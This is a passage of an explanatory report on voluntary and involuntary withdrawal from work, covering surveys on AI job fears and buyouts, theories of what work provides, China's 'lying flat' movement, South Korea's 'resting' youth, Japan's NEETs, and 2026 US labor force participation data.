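Jacobs asked workers how likely AI was to replace their job within ten years. In all four groups, those who thought it more likely had lower reservation incomes. The difference was 2 to 4 points for each standard deviation of perceived risk, and it was larger among intrinsic and community workers than among transactional ones. In the first experiment, Pelc similarly found that people in routine occupations, which are easier to automate, were more willing to accept a buyout, as were people who thought they might lose their job to automation.

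The link between fearing AI and accepting less money to stop working has several possible explanations. The fear itself could plausibly lower the amount people would accept. A worker who is 20 years from retirement but expects to lose the job in ten expects to give up only ten years of pay in return for 20 years of guaranteed income. Dull, repetitive jobs may also be both easy to automate and easy to leave. Pessimistic people may expect the worst from AI and also set a low price on their own work. A person who has already lost interest in a job may find it easier to believe that a machine could do it.

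Jacobs adjusted for income, age, education, country and broad type of occupation, but not for a person's temperament or how dull their particular job is. He also measured beliefs and reservation incomes in a single survey, so the data cannot show which came first. He says the result does not establish cause. To test whether the beliefs affect reservation incomes, researchers could give a random half of respondents credible information that AI will soon do their job, and see whether they ask for less money to stop working than the others do.

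Some of these people may also not see AI as a threat. Among workers who expect AI to replace them, about half of those in the intrinsic, community and status-driven groups still think it will be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with only 23 percent of transactional workers.

### Why so many people say they would quit and so few winners do

Three-quarters of Jacobs's respondents said they would leave work in exchange for their full salary. Yet most lottery winners keep working, and even among the biggest winners in Massachusetts, the money led only about four in ten to stop. The lottery evidence suggests that, if anything, people exaggerate their readiness to leave when the question is hypothetical, although Jacobs warns that they may exaggerate their attachment to work.

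Much of the gap may come from whether the money is conditional on quitting. Jacobs's respondents would be paid only if they gave up their salary, whereas lottery winners can have both the prize and a salary. This makes a very large difference in the logarithmic model from the beginning of this report. Suppose a worker would quit in return for 80 percent of their pay, which means that freedom from the job is worth a 20 percent cut in income to them. If they instead receive an unconditional income equal to their pay, quitting would halve their total income, so they stay. They would quit only once the unconditional income reached four times their pay, because quitting would then cut their total income by 20 percent, from five times their pay to four.

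If utility is logarithmic in income, someone who would accept a share s of their pay to stop working would quit once their unconditional income reached s/(1 − s) times their pay. That is 1.5 times for a person who would accept 60 percent and nine times for one who would accept 90 percent. A person who insists on full pay would never quit, however rich they became. If the income effect were weaker than logarithmic utility implies, the multiples would be larger.

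In the Gallup poll, 31 percent of American workers said they would stop working if they won $10 million. At a return of 3 percent, the prize would yield $300,000 a year, five times a salary of $60,000. The model's formula implies that, with that income, people who would accept a buyout of 83 percent of their salary or less would quit. They make up a little over half of Jacobs's respondents, so the difference between a buyout and an unconditional income could explain up to half the gap between Jacobs's 75 percent and Gallup's 31 percent.

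Pelc's third experiment suggests that people do not think about this difference when they answer. Respondents considered a lottery prize that would provide their current income for life, and a government program that would pay the same amount only if they stopped working. Lottery winners who kept working would double their income, so the model predicts far more quitting under the program. But according to Pelc's *Appendix*, average willingness to stop was 6.58 out of 10 after the lottery win and 6.34 under the program. Dislike of government payments explains some of the gap between prediction and result, since Republicans were less willing than others to join the program but no less willing to quit after a win. In the first experiment, though, naming the government as the payer lowered willingness by only about 0.4 points. Many respondents probably imagined the prize replacing their salary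 and forgot that they could have both, which real winners are reminded of every payday. The experiment is an imperfect test because only 54 percent of its respondents had a job to leave.

Jacobs's and Pelc's questions are about leaving a current job, which people can do without giving up work. Some lottery winners left one job and took another. Actually leaving also means telling a boss, losing colleagues and perhaps being unable to return, which survey respondents can easily ignore.

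Jacobs's figures are therefore most useful for predicting how people would respond to a buyout. They probably overstate how many would quit working if everyone received a dividend from AI profits and could keep it while employed. They also don't directly show how people would respond to payments as small as the $1,000 a month in the Texas and Illinois trial, which was a much smaller share of average pay than Jacobs's lowest offer.

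### What work provides besides pay

In a US poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67 percent of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. In 1981, the psychologist Marie Jahoda gave the best-known account of why this might be so. She distinguished the "manifest" purpose of a job, which is to earn a living, from five "latent" benefits that people get without seeking them: structure to the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and involvement in a purpose larger than their own. Jahoda argued that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these latent benefits.

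David Fryer replied to Jahoda in 1986 that lack of money causes most of the harm of not working, because people who cannot pay their bills lose control over their lives and cannot plan. If he is right, a generous income in an economy made rich by AI would remove most of that harm, but on Jahoda's view people would still lack much of what they need.

Creed and Macintyre compared the two theories in a 2001 study of unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the best single predictor of how well people felt. Status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. European studies also find that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and that when they drop out of clubs and outings, it is often mainly because of the cost. Jacobs's results fit this pattern. Workers who value company most ask for hardly more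 to stop working than those who work for the money. They can find company elsewhere, but a sense of purpose seems harder to replace.

### Does choice make the difference?

How people fare without a job depends greatly on why they don't have one. Chan and colleagues report that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and mental health, and that the harm grows the longer it lasts. Day-to-day mood suffers less, because unemployed people spend more of the day on things they enjoy. Retired people mostly do well, and over 90 percent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70 percent changed little, 25 percent felt worse at first and then recovered, and 5 percent improved. No group became permanently less happy, although the study included only people who lived at least eight years after retiring.

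Chan and colleagues think that choice is a major reason for the difference. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees say that ill health, a layoff or family duties forced them to stop working, and their well-being falls much as it does among the unemployed. Research on mothers also suggests that choice matters. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worse than any other group, including those who worked for the money but would rather have been at home.

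But healthy people with savings can often decide when to retire, while ill or poor people may not have a choice. This difference alone would make chosen retirement look better than forced retirement. Suppose that healthy retirees rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and ill ones at 5, whether or not they chose to stop working. If half of those who had to retire are ill, compared with a tenth of those who chose to, the first group will average 6.5 and the second 7.7, even though choice has no effect.

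The studies in the review adjust for health and income, and people who chose to retire still report better physical and mental well-being. This makes the simplest version of the objection less likely, but it doesn't settle the question. Surveys measure health roughly, so they may miss an illness that both ended a career and made the person unhappy. The studies also rely on retirees to say whether they had a choice, and someone miserable in retirement may be more inclined to remember it as forced. Similarly, depression could make a mother at home both unhappy and inclined to wish she were somewhere else.

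Factory closures provide better evidence about forced exits, because healthy and unhealthy workers lose their jobs together. A study in Denmark found that workers' risk of death was 79 percent higher in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11 percent higher 20 years later, despite the country's generous welfare state. This is strong evidence that losing a job does harm, but weaker evidence about the effects of choosing to leave one, because the workers were compared with people who kept their jobs rather than people who decided to leave.

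Other studies suggest that some of the apparent benefit of choice comes from social approval. When unemployed Germans officially became pensioners at retirement age, their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found 23 percent less depression once people had passed their country's early retirement age. Health and wealth cannot easily explain why the same person would change so quickly. Neither can choice, since these people had not gained the option of a job, but they had reached an age at which nobody expected them to work. A British study found that unemployment also hurts less when a person's partner, or many people in their region, are out of work too.

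The harm of being forced out of work is well established, but it is less certain that people who cannot now afford to stop would do as well as today's voluntary retirees if AI wealth gave them the choice. They would be younger and often in worse health, and at first most people their age would still be working. The trial in Texas and Illinois is the closest to a direct test, and its recipients' gain in life satisfaction had disappeared by the third year. But that result is an average across all recipients, most of whom had not stopped working because of the money.

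### Memory, purpose and volunteering

Stopping work can harm people in ways they do not notice, even when they choose it. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries whose retirement policies lead people to stop working at different ages, regardless of their cognitive ability. They concluded that early retirement causes a significant loss of cognitive ability, and later studies in the United States and Britain found the same. Countries also differ in schooling and health care, so the comparison would be less convincing without those later studies. Many people who retire early because a pension is available do so willingly, so having a choice may not protect them. Nobody knows whether people who stopped working at 35 would suffer the same loss.

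Retirement also tends to reduce people's sense of purpose slightly. But among people who leave physically hard jobs with little freedom, purpose often rises.

Volunteering may replace some of what a job provides. Chan and colleagues cite studies of older adults in which volunteers had better health, memory and life satisfaction. The benefits appeared at one hour a week and grew only marginally beyond two. Such a large benefit from one hour is suspicious, because people have to be fairly well to volunteer at all, and volunteering may be more a sign of good health than a cause of it. The benefits are greater when volunteers do a variety of things and feel appreciated, which fits Jahoda's emphasis on status and shared purpose. Caring for relatives has more mixed effects. Occasional babysitting is associated with better mental health among grandparents, but raising a grandchild full-time often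 causes stress.

It is also uncertain how many people would take up such activities. In Jacobs's survey, about half of workers in most groups said they would volunteer or care for others. But the recipients in Texas and Illinois spent no more time on childcare than the control group did.

People who stop working may also be unable to start again later. Spouses who depend on a partner's income are the clearest example. Women with their own earnings find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage. After a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45 percent, compared with 21 percent for men, largely because many women had given up years of paid work to raise children. Someone who left work at 35 to live on a state dividend would run a similar risk, because a later government could cut the payment.

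## Why do young people in East Asia talk of lying flat?

For five years, some young people in China have recommended "lying flat" (*tang ping*), which means no longer competing for a good career and doing only as much work as a simple life requires. They recommend it even without a payment, whereas most workers in the surveys by Jacobs and Pelc wanted a large one before they would stop working. Lying flat belongs mainly to the second route out of work, in which people leave because the available jobs disappoint them.

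The phrase spread from "Lying Flat Is Justice", a post that Luo Huazhong, then 31, published on the forum Baidu Tieba in April 2021. According to Deccan Herald's *Chinese millennials are chilling and Beijing isn't happy about it*, Luo had left a factory job five years earlier, cycled 1,300 miles from Sichuan to Tibet, and planned to live on occasional work and $60 a month from his savings. Global Voices' *Lying down flat as passive resistance in China* (2021) reproduces some of the Chinese text, in which Luo wrote that he had not worked for more than two years and saw nothing wrong with it. He attributed the pressure he felt to people comparing themselves with one another and to his elders' traditional ideas. He wrote that he could sleep in a barrel in the sun like Diogenes, or live in a cave like Heraclitus.

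Sixty dollars a month is $720 a year, roughly one month's pay in a Chinese factory at the time. Luo had cut his needs so far that a few weeks of work could cover a year, which has much the same effect on working hours as cheaper necessities. He gave up nearly everything else that money buys. Others who took up the idea listed things to do without: a flat, a car, marriage, children and most shopping.

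*Lying Flat* (2023) describes the attitude as a reaction to "involution" (*neijuan*), a 2020 buzzword for competition in schools and workplaces that gets fiercer without making anyone better off. Many people used "lying flat" (*tangping*) as a joke, and one of the essay's examples is a photograph of a fat cat on its back, captioned "Tangping Monday". The translator's introduction to *Sun Liping on Lying Flat* summarizes the sociologist's view that the idea appeals well beyond young slackers and preoccupies much of China's overworked middle class, most of whom still go to the office.

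### The state's answer and the later slang

Censors deleted Luo's post within weeks, and state media attacked the idea. The internet regulator told platforms to restrict new posts about it and online shops to stop selling lying-flat merchandise, according to directives that The New York Times obtained. In a speech published in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* in October 2021, Xi Jinping called for open routes of upward mobility so that more people could get rich, and said China should avoid both involution and lying flat. He also warned against "welfarism" that supports lazy people, ruling out a state income that would let the young live without working.

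More terms followed. "Let it rot" (*bai lan*), which became popular in 2022, means no longer trying to rescue a bad situation. It came from basketball fans, who used it for teams that lose on purpose. "Full-time children", a term from around 2023, are adults who live with their parents and do housework, errands and care in return for an allowance. The "rat people" of 2025 describe spending their days in bed with a phone and takeaway food, avoiding company. They mostly report exhaustion, whereas Luo's post defended a way of life. In September 2025 the regulator began a two-month campaign against posts that stir up negative feelings, including those arguing that hard work is useless.

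### Long hours, expensive homes and too many graduates

The best-known complaint is the "996" schedule at technology companies, a 72-hour week of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. Few Chinese people work that much, but employees of Chinese enterprises averaged 48.3 hours a week in September 2026, according to now財經's *【中國經濟】9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026). Firstpost's *Chinese millennials are 'chilling' in resistance against 9 to 9 work culture* adds that home prices were rising faster than incomes in 2021, and that many young people feared being the first generation to do no better than their parents. Home prices have since fallen while the slang has become gloomier, so housing was probably not the main cause.

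A shortage of jobs for graduates is a more plausible explanation. Chinese universities produced 9.09 million graduates in 2021 and 12.22 million in 2025, far more than the growth in the office jobs they had studied for. Urban unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the National Bureau of Statistics then stopped publishing the figure. When it resumed in January 2024, it excluded students, because many of them wanted only part-time work. The first new figure, for December 2023, was 14.9 percent. The two series are not comparable, so the drop is weak evidence that jobs had become easier to find.

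On the new basis, China's youth unemployment rate was 18.9 percent in August 2026, matching the previous high, according to Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026). The high August rate was partly seasonal, since each year's graduates start looking for work in summer. By October the rate was 17.2 percent, compared with 7.3 percent at ages 25 to 29 and 3.9 percent at ages 30 to 59 (钛媒体, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). Unemployment is concentrated among people looking for their first proper job.

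### Effort as a bet on a reward

Studying for years, passing exams and working 60-hour weeks are bets on a future reward, such as a secure job, a home or a family. People lower the stake when the reward shrinks or becomes less likely. Let R be how much better life would be with a good job than without one, and q the chance of getting it with full effort. A person chooses effort e, between 0 and 1, to maximize

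q·e·R − k·e²/2

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the burden of effort, scaled by k. The best choice of effort is e = qR/k, which makes the bet worth (qR)²/(2k). With R and k both at 100 and q at 0.8, effort is 0.8 and the bet is worth 32. If q halves to 0.4, effort also halves, but the value of the bet falls by three-quarters, to 8. Entering the contest usually requires a fixed sacrifice, such as rent in a big city or a year of exam preparation. If that sacrifice equals 10, a person competes hard when q is 0.8 but stays out when it is 0.4. A moderate fall in the odds can therefore make some people try less and others stop trying.

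Dropping out in this example is not an income effect, because nobody has become richer. Money still matters, because R depends on how bad life is without the good job. People with nothing else to live on will go hungry if they don't get it, so they keep trying even at very poor odds. If their parents will feed them, R is smaller and dropping out is easier.

One clear weakness of the model is that worse odds make some people try harder. South Korean students who expect a difficult job market stay at university to collect qualifications. Xinhua's *S. Korea's youth unemployment after graduation rises amid longer joblessness* (2026) gives the average time to finish a degree as 4 years and 5.7 months, the longest since records began in 2007. When people compete for a fixed number of posts, those just below the cutoff have a strong reason to work harder, and those who think they are far behind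 are the most likely to give up. The competition also limits how far lying flat can spread, since each person who leaves improves the odds for those who stay.

### How much behavior lies behind the talk in China?

There is plenty of evidence that people like the idea of lying flat, but it is weak. In a poll on the social network Weibo in the spring of 2021, 61 percent of about 241,000 participants said they wanted to lie flat. However, the participants had chosen to take part, they could answer "yes" without working any less, and nobody checked what they did afterwards.

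Figures on working hours show no sign that people with jobs are slowing down. Employees of Chinese enterprises worked about 47 hours a week on average when Luo's post appeared, and slightly more in September 2026. This average covers all ages, so it could hide shorter weeks among the young, and it leaves out anyone who has quit. Unemployment figures leave out people who are not looking for work, so China's youth unemployment rate would fall if many young people stopped looking and lay flat.

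In 2023 the Peking University economist Zhang Dandan estimated that 16 million young people who were not students were at home, lying flat or living off their parents. Adding all of them to the unemployed would have raised the youth rate for March 2023 from the official 19.7 percent to as much as 46.5 percent. The higher figure is an upper limit because it treats everyone at home as wanting a job, including those who were ill, caring for children or content. By Zhang's estimate, the young people at home whom the official rate left out outnumbered the officially unemployed by more than two to one.

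Some people moved to cheaper places so they could work less, and the town of Dali in Yunnan became a favorite. By the autumn of 2026, some of them were looking for jobs again, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by EconoTimes in *China's Youth Joblessness Stands at 18%* (2026). These are anecdotes, but they fit with Luo's $60 a month, because people who live on savings can stay out of work only until the savings run out.

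### South Korea's count of people who are "just resting"

South Korea measures something close to lying flat in its monthly labor force survey. People who neither work nor look for work report what they mainly did in the past week, and one possible answer is that they "rested". This category leaves out anyone who was studying, preparing for a job, keeping house or raising children.

The share of Koreans in their twenties who were resting doubled from 3.6 percent in 2005 to 7.2 percent, or about 410,000 people, in 2025, according to Korea Development Institute figures in Asia Business Daily's *The Paradox of 'Low Unemployment'*. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, gives a much higher figure of 22.3 percent for ages 20 to 34, but this appears to be a share of young people without jobs, not of all young people.

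The numbers then fell in 2026. *퇴사 1년 넘은 2030 '쉬었음' 4.5만명↓…역대 최대폭 감소* (박, 2026) uses the survey's individual records to count 668,000 people in their twenties and thirties who were resting in October, 45 percent of whom had left their last job at least a year before. This long-term group had grown from about 248,000 in October 2023 to 346,000 in October 2025, then shrank by 45,000 in a year, the largest October fall since 2003. Over the same year, the number of people out of work for at least as long who were attending schools or job-training academies rose by 47,000. Many of those who stopped resting seem to have gone back to studying for qualifications, though the population in this age range is also shrinking.

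In the survey, about one in three resting young people say they are resting because they can't find the job they want. *'쉬었음' 청년 3명 중 1명 "원하는 일자리 찾기 어려워"* (오, 2026) reports that this share rose by 5 percentage points among people in their thirties in the year to August 2026. The jobs on offer have also become less secure. In August 2026, a record 46 percent of South Korean workers aged 15 to 29 were in temporary, part-time or other nonregular jobs (EconoTimes, *South Korea's Youth Nonregular Work Share Reaches Record 46%*, 2026). The Bank of Korea also blames slow growth, AI's effects on the labor market, and companies' growing preference for experienced workers, which The Korea Times (2026) lists as structural causes.

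Companies that hire only a few beginners at a time also train them less. *청년 비경제활동인구 고찰* (이, 2026), a Korea Labor Institute study, draws on interviews with four personnel managers, four young employees and ten young people without work. One had been given sole responsibility for tasks beyond their ability, came to dread the work and quit. Another feared that a job would cost more in hospital bills than it paid. The interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they describe people who tried working and found the terms bad, which can't be learned from counts of how many young people are resting.

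Waiting for a better job can be sensible, up to a point. The Bank of Korea estimates that each past year of unemployment lowers a young person's current real wage by 6.7 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Additional Year of Youth Unemployment Leads to a 6.7% Drop*. Suppose a small company pays 60 percent of what a large one does, and a graduate with 30 working years ahead can join the small one now or wait three years for a chance at the large one. The wait would reduce later pay by about 19 percent at either company, so it would raise expected lifetime earnings only if the chance of getting into the large one were above about 55 percent. A graduate who starts with good odds but slightly overestimates them could easily wait too long.

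### Withdrawal or hidden unemployment?

Another explanation is that young people would work if decent jobs existed, and that "lying flat" and "resting" are proud or neutral names for unemployment. South Korea's figures for July 2026 support this. Youth unemployment jumped that month because people who had not been looking for work began to apply when civil service exams and public hiring opened, as a statistics official explained in Asia Business Daily's *July Employment Increases by 108,000... Youth Unemployment Hits Four-Year High* (2026). People who had settled into a life without work would not have started applying so quickly.

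In August, the number of resting people aged 15 to 29 fell for the seventh month in a row, to 395,000, while youth unemployment rose to 5.4 percent, its highest in four years, according to 서울신문's *'쉬었음' 벗어나 구직 나섰지만 청년 취업자 46개월 연속 감소* (2026). The share of young people with jobs was 44.1 percent and had fallen for 28 months, according to The Korea Times's *'I feel sorry toward my parents'* (2026). Young people were looking for work again but not finding it. The resting category might also hide some unemployment. Given that about 7.8 million Koreans are in this age group, the August rate would be about 8.7 percent if the third of resting people who can't find the job they want counted as unemployed, and nearly 15 percent if all 395,000 did.

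Other evidence points to real withdrawal. The Bank of Korea found that the number of resting young people who said they did not want a job rose from 287,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in 2025, according to ZUM's *More young Koreans abandon job searches*. The Korea Labor Institute study puts the number of unmarried people aged 19 to 39 who had finished their education, lived with their parents and were outside the labor force at about 919,000 in 2024. Half of them said they wanted a job, down from 60 percent in 2020. Among those who wanted a job, the share who said they could have started one in the previous week fell from nearly all in 2015 to about 62 percent in 2024. Some of the others were in the middle of a course, and some may have wanted a job in principle but dreaded starting one.

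People who say they don't want a job may still take one if it pays enough. The Bank of Korea also asked resting young people for the lowest annual pay they would accept. The average was about 31 million won ($21,000), much the same as among other young people without work and only about a fifth more than a full-time job pays at the 2026 minimum wage. So they are not holding out for exceptional salaries, and the obstacle must be either something else about the jobs, such as security, hours or prospects, or employers' unwillingness to hire them.

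Both readings can be true of the same person, such as a graduate who turns down warehouse work after AI has taken over the analyst's job he trained for. Unemployment can also turn into withdrawal over time. The Bank of Korea estimates that each extra year of unemployment makes a young person 4 percent more likely to stop looking for work, although those who stay unemployed longest may have been the most likely to give up from the start. On balance, hidden unemployment explains the recent changes in the Korean figures better than a change of values does. The growing number of people who say they don't want a job suggests that withdrawal is real too, but it seems to result more from bad prospects than from comfort.

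### Parents pay for it

In most of these cases, the money comes from the family. Unlike a lottery winner's household, the family has gained no new income, so the parents consume less, save less or retire later to let an adult child stay at home. "Full-time children" have made this arrangement explicit. It is possible on this scale only because the parents' generation did well out of decades of rapid growth and often owns a home, so withdrawal still depends on wealth, though the parents' generation earned it.

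The Korea Labor Institute study gives only weak support to the expectation that young people with richer parents withdraw more. Using an older household survey of people aged 19 to 39, it compares unmarried dependents in their parents' homes with a group of mostly married householders who are strong in the job market. Each step up a ten-step scale of household income multiplies the odds of being in the first group by about 1.6. But a dependent's household income includes what parents in their fifties earn, while a young householder's income is mainly their own, so dependents would appear to come from richer households even if parental money had no effect on work. The dependent group also includes many people who work, about 30 percent of all employed young people.

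Family support can make people feel guilty in a way that a dividend would not. The Korea Times describes Koo, a 28-year-old whose contract is about to end. He is looking for another job and says he feels sorry toward his parents. This guilt probably sends some people who could afford to stay at home back to work. It may also lead others to call themselves "resting" or "lying flat", since either sounds better than being unable to find a job.

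### What happened in Japan

Young people in Japan began withdrawing from work about twenty years before the talk of lying flat. Companies cut graduate hiring sharply after the country's asset bubble burst, and by the early 2000s the government counted about 640,000 NEETs, young people not in employment, education or training. The official count stopped at age 34, so people dropped out of it when they turned 35, even if they had not found work.

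Some of the NEETs of 2002 appear in later surveys of *hikikomori*, recluses who have barely left home for at least six months. In 2018 Japan's Cabinet Office sampled 5,000 people aged 40 to 64 and got 3,248 replies. Only 47 respondents were recluses, which suggests a national total of 613,000, give or take about 170,000. A survey three years earlier had found 541,000 aged 15 to 39, so reclusion was at least as common in middle age as in youth. About half of the older group had been recluses for at least seven years. Many had worked for years and withdrew after leaving a job, so the older group was not made up only of former NEETs. Recluses are an extreme group, often with mental health problems, and most young people who talk of lying flat will never resemble them.

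But the Japanese evidence does show how family support ends. In Japan, the "8050 problem" refers to households in which a parent in their eighties supports a child in their fifties. The parent's pension often pays for both of them, and it stops when the parent dies.

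## Are Americans leaving the labor force by choice?

The share of Americans who had a job or were looking for one fell to 61.5 percent in June 2026 and 61.4 percent in July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* (2026) notes that, outside the pandemic, this participation rate had last been so low in 1976. Unemployment fell slightly over the same months, so the missing workers were not looking for jobs. Many of them may have decided to stop working, but the figures could also reflect people giving up their job search or a large generation reaching retirement age.

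| Month in 2026 | Participation, ages 16 and over | Participation, ages 25–54 | Unemployment | Outside the labor force but want a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 61.8% | 83.9% | 4.3% | – |
| June | 61.5% | 83.3% | 4.2% | 6.0 million |
| July | 61.4% | 83.4% | 4.1% | 5.9 million |
| August | 61.6% | 83.4% | 4.1% | 5.7 million |
| September | 61.8% | 83.7% | 4.2% | 5.8 million |
| October | 61.9% | – | 4.1% | 6.0 million |
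| November | 61.8% | – | 4.0% | 5.5 million |

By October the overall labor force participation rate was back above its May level. It was still well below the 62.5 percent of November 2025, but most of that gap has little to do with people choosing to leave work.

### How much of the fall was a change in behavior?

Comparisons with 2025 are misleading because of how the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its population estimates. It weights its monthly survey to match the Census Bureau's estimates, and every January it adopts new ones without revising its older figures. The January 2026 update raised the estimated share of people aged 65 and over by 0.62 percentage points, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026). In the three previous years, the update changed that share by at most 0.14 points.

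About 19 percent of people aged 65 and over are in the labor force, compared with about 84 percent of "prime-age" people (those aged 25 to 54). Moving 0.62 percent of the population from the younger group to the older one lowers the overall rate by 0.4 points (0.62 × 0.65), even if nobody's behavior changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* gives the same figure. The population control update also cut the estimated number of people with jobs by 1.4 million.

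Alexander Bick, who wrote the St. Louis Fed analysis, separated changes in behavior from changes in the population. The overall participation rate P is the sum of each age group's share of the population, s, multiplied by that group's own participation rate, p. The change in P between two dates is

ΔP = Σ s·Δp + Σ (p − P)·Δs

where s, p and P without a Δ are averages of the two dates. The first sum measures behavior, meaning people of a given age becoming more or less likely to be in the labor force. The second measures the changing age mix. By Bick's measure, participation fell by 0.82 points between December 2025 and June 2026. The January update accounted for 0.35 points, continued aging for 0.14 and behavior for 0.33. The prime-age rate fell by 0.47 points, and since this group is nearly half of the population, it contributed about 0.22 of the 0.33.

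Almost all of the change in behavior came in June, when prime-age participation fell by about 0.6 points. Outside the early months of the pandemic, it had not moved that much in one month since January 1968. Bick wrote that a further fall would be evidence of a real change in behavior, but a stable rate would suggest that June was a correction after an unusually high start to the year. In January, prime-age participation was the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Employ America's *Labor market recap January 2026* (2026). The rate did not fall further after June, and by September it had regained 0.4 of the 0.6 points, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026).

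The same method explains nearly all of the fall over the full year. Before rounding, participation fell by 0.64 percentage points between November 2025 and November 2026. The January update accounts for about 0.4 points of that, and Bick estimates that a year of aging accounts for another 0.25. That leaves almost none of the fall to be explained by people of a given age becoming less willing to work, although each figure is an estimate and rounding could hide a small change.

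The update to the population estimates also affects how to read the November jobs report. Rainey wrote that the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, similarly argued that unemployment had fallen in November for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, replied that the fall of a million comes from comparing figures from before and after the update. In the Bureau's experimental series, which applies the new population estimates to earlier months, the labor force grew by 337,000. Since unemployment also fell, employment must have grown by roughly 1.25 million, whereas the official figures show it falling slightly.

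Gould's point about November does not depend on the update, because the October and November figures both use the new estimates. The labor force did shrink by 178,000, but the survey is too small to measure such a change reliably. The Bureau says that a monthly change in the number of people with jobs, for example, has to be about 650,000 to be statistically significant. Berger's reading of the year is therefore more convincing, though the Census Bureau will soon publish new estimates that could change it again.

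### Aging, immigration, schooling and illness

Aging matters even more over longer periods. Participation fell by 1.5 points between June 2019 and June 2026, but Bick estimates that changes in the population alone would have lowered it by 1.7. So at a given age, Americans had on balance become slightly more likely to be in the labor force. Employ America's *The labor force participation decline is mostly aging and elderly retirement* (2026) covers only the year to July 2026 and uses narrower age groups. It attributes 0.55 of the 0.80-point fall to the age mix and another 0.11 to lower participation among people aged 65 and over. Lower participation among people under 65 accounts for the remaining 0.14 points or so.

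Most retired people stopped working because a pension, savings or Social Security supports them, which makes retirement the most common form of voluntary withdrawal. But if a 70-year-old today is as likely to be retired as a 70-year-old was ten years ago, a rise in the number of 70-year-olds is not evidence that people have become less willing to work. An AI boom that made people richer should lower participation at each age, probably starting with people in their early sixties. Axios reports that the economist Jed Kolko found no increase in early retirement. Participation among people aged 55 and over fell because the baby boomers moved into the older part of that group.

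Immigration affects the number of workers much more than the participation rate. In October 2026, 66.5 percent of foreign-born people were in the labor force, compared with 61.0 percent of people born in the United States. If the foreign-born share of the population fell by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, this difference would lower the overall rate by less than 0.06 points. The true effect could be somewhat larger, since recent immigrants are more likely than earlier ones to be of working age. The January update included lower estimates of net immigration, so the 0.4 points already include some of this effect.

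Students are less likely to have jobs, but people who have finished a degree are more likely to work. Among Americans aged 25 and over, 71 percent of those with a bachelor's degree were in the labor force in October, compared with 57 percent of those with only a high school diploma. Age explains part of the gap, since older people are less likely to have degrees. Hornstein and Kudlyak (2026), in *Trends in Labor Force Participation and Unemployment, 1976-2024*, followed 44 groups defined by age, sex and education, and found that aging and rising education explain most of the long-run changes in overall participation and unemployment.

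The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in 2024 to 61.1 percent in 2034, and people aged 16 to 24 contribute most to that decline, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). This is partly because there will be fewer of them and partly because the Bureau expects a smaller share of them to work or look for work. The projection extends past trends, so it cannot show whether those outside the labor force will be studying, discouraged or content to live on their parents' money.

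Illness and disability account for a substantial minority of people outside the labor force. In October 2026, about 8 percent of all men aged 16 to 64 reported a disability, compared with 23 percent of those who were neither working nor looking for work. Among women who were neither working nor looking, the share was 15 percent. These figures are only a rough limit on how many people illness keeps from working, because the survey covers difficulties such as trouble walking, hearing or concentrating, and 42 percent of the men who reported one were in the labor force.

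### Choice or discouragement?

The most direct evidence is survey data on whether people outside the labor force want a job. If discouragement had caused the summer decline, the number who wanted one should have risen. Instead, it fell by 125,000 between June and July, while the total number of people outside the labor force rose by 381,000. Bloomberg's *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job* (2026) similarly found that people who wanted a job made up only a small fraction of the increase since January.

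This is evidence against mass discouragement, but only weak evidence of choice. Someone who has just turned 66 and retired is likely to say they don't want a job, so aging would produce the same result. The monthly answers also vary a lot. The number who wanted a job rose by 234,000 in October, then fell by 547,000 in November, when the number of discouraged workers also fell, from 448,000 to 328,000. So many people probably didn't change their minds about working in two months.

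Wages provide another test, because pay should rise if people withdraw while employers still want as many workers, and weaken if employers need fewer. Over the year to November 2026, average hourly pay rose by 3.0 percent and prices by 3.7 percent, according to Rainey, so an hour of work bought slightly less. This fits poorly with the idea that a large voluntary withdrawal was the main force in the labor market. It does not rule out a small one, because rising energy or housing prices can reduce real pay whatever workers do.

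A third kind of evidence is whether people return when employers start hiring. The Economic Policy Institute reports that men without college degrees and Black men joined the labor force in substantial numbers during the strong job markets of the late 2010s and the recovery from the pandemic. Many of those men had been outside the labor force but had not left it for good. Their return does not prove that their earlier absence was involuntary, because a strong job market also raises wages, and a man who freely turned down $15 an hour may accept $20. To tell whether he had chosen not to work, researchers would need to know what jobs he could have had at the time.

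Happiness might also help distinguish people who chose to leave the labor force from those who gave up looking for work. In his study of the fall in US participation after 2007, the economist Alan Krueger found that young people outside the labor force seemed "remarkably content" and were in a relatively good mood during the day. That would be surprising if most of them were desperate for work. But many of them are students, and people can be content for now with a situation they did not choose, such as living with their parents because no employer replied to their applications.

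How people spend their days is a better guide to what keeps them from working. The St. Louis Fed's *How Are 'Disconnected' Young Adults Spending Their Time?* (2026) examines survey data on young adults who neither work nor study, a group similar to the NEETs counted in other countries. The results suggest that these young adults are constrained in how they can use their time rather than inactive. A young mother who cares for a baby because childcare would cost most of her wage is outside the labor force and may tell the survey that she doesn't want a job, but she has not withdrawn to have more free time.

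### Why fewer men work

The long decline in labor force participation among prime-age men is the strongest American evidence of a real change in behavior, because aging can explain little of it. About 95 percent of men aged 25 to 54 were in the labor force around 1970, compared with about 88 percent in 2015, according to the economist Remy Levin in Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026). In today's population, that drop means about 4.5 million fewer men working or looking for work.

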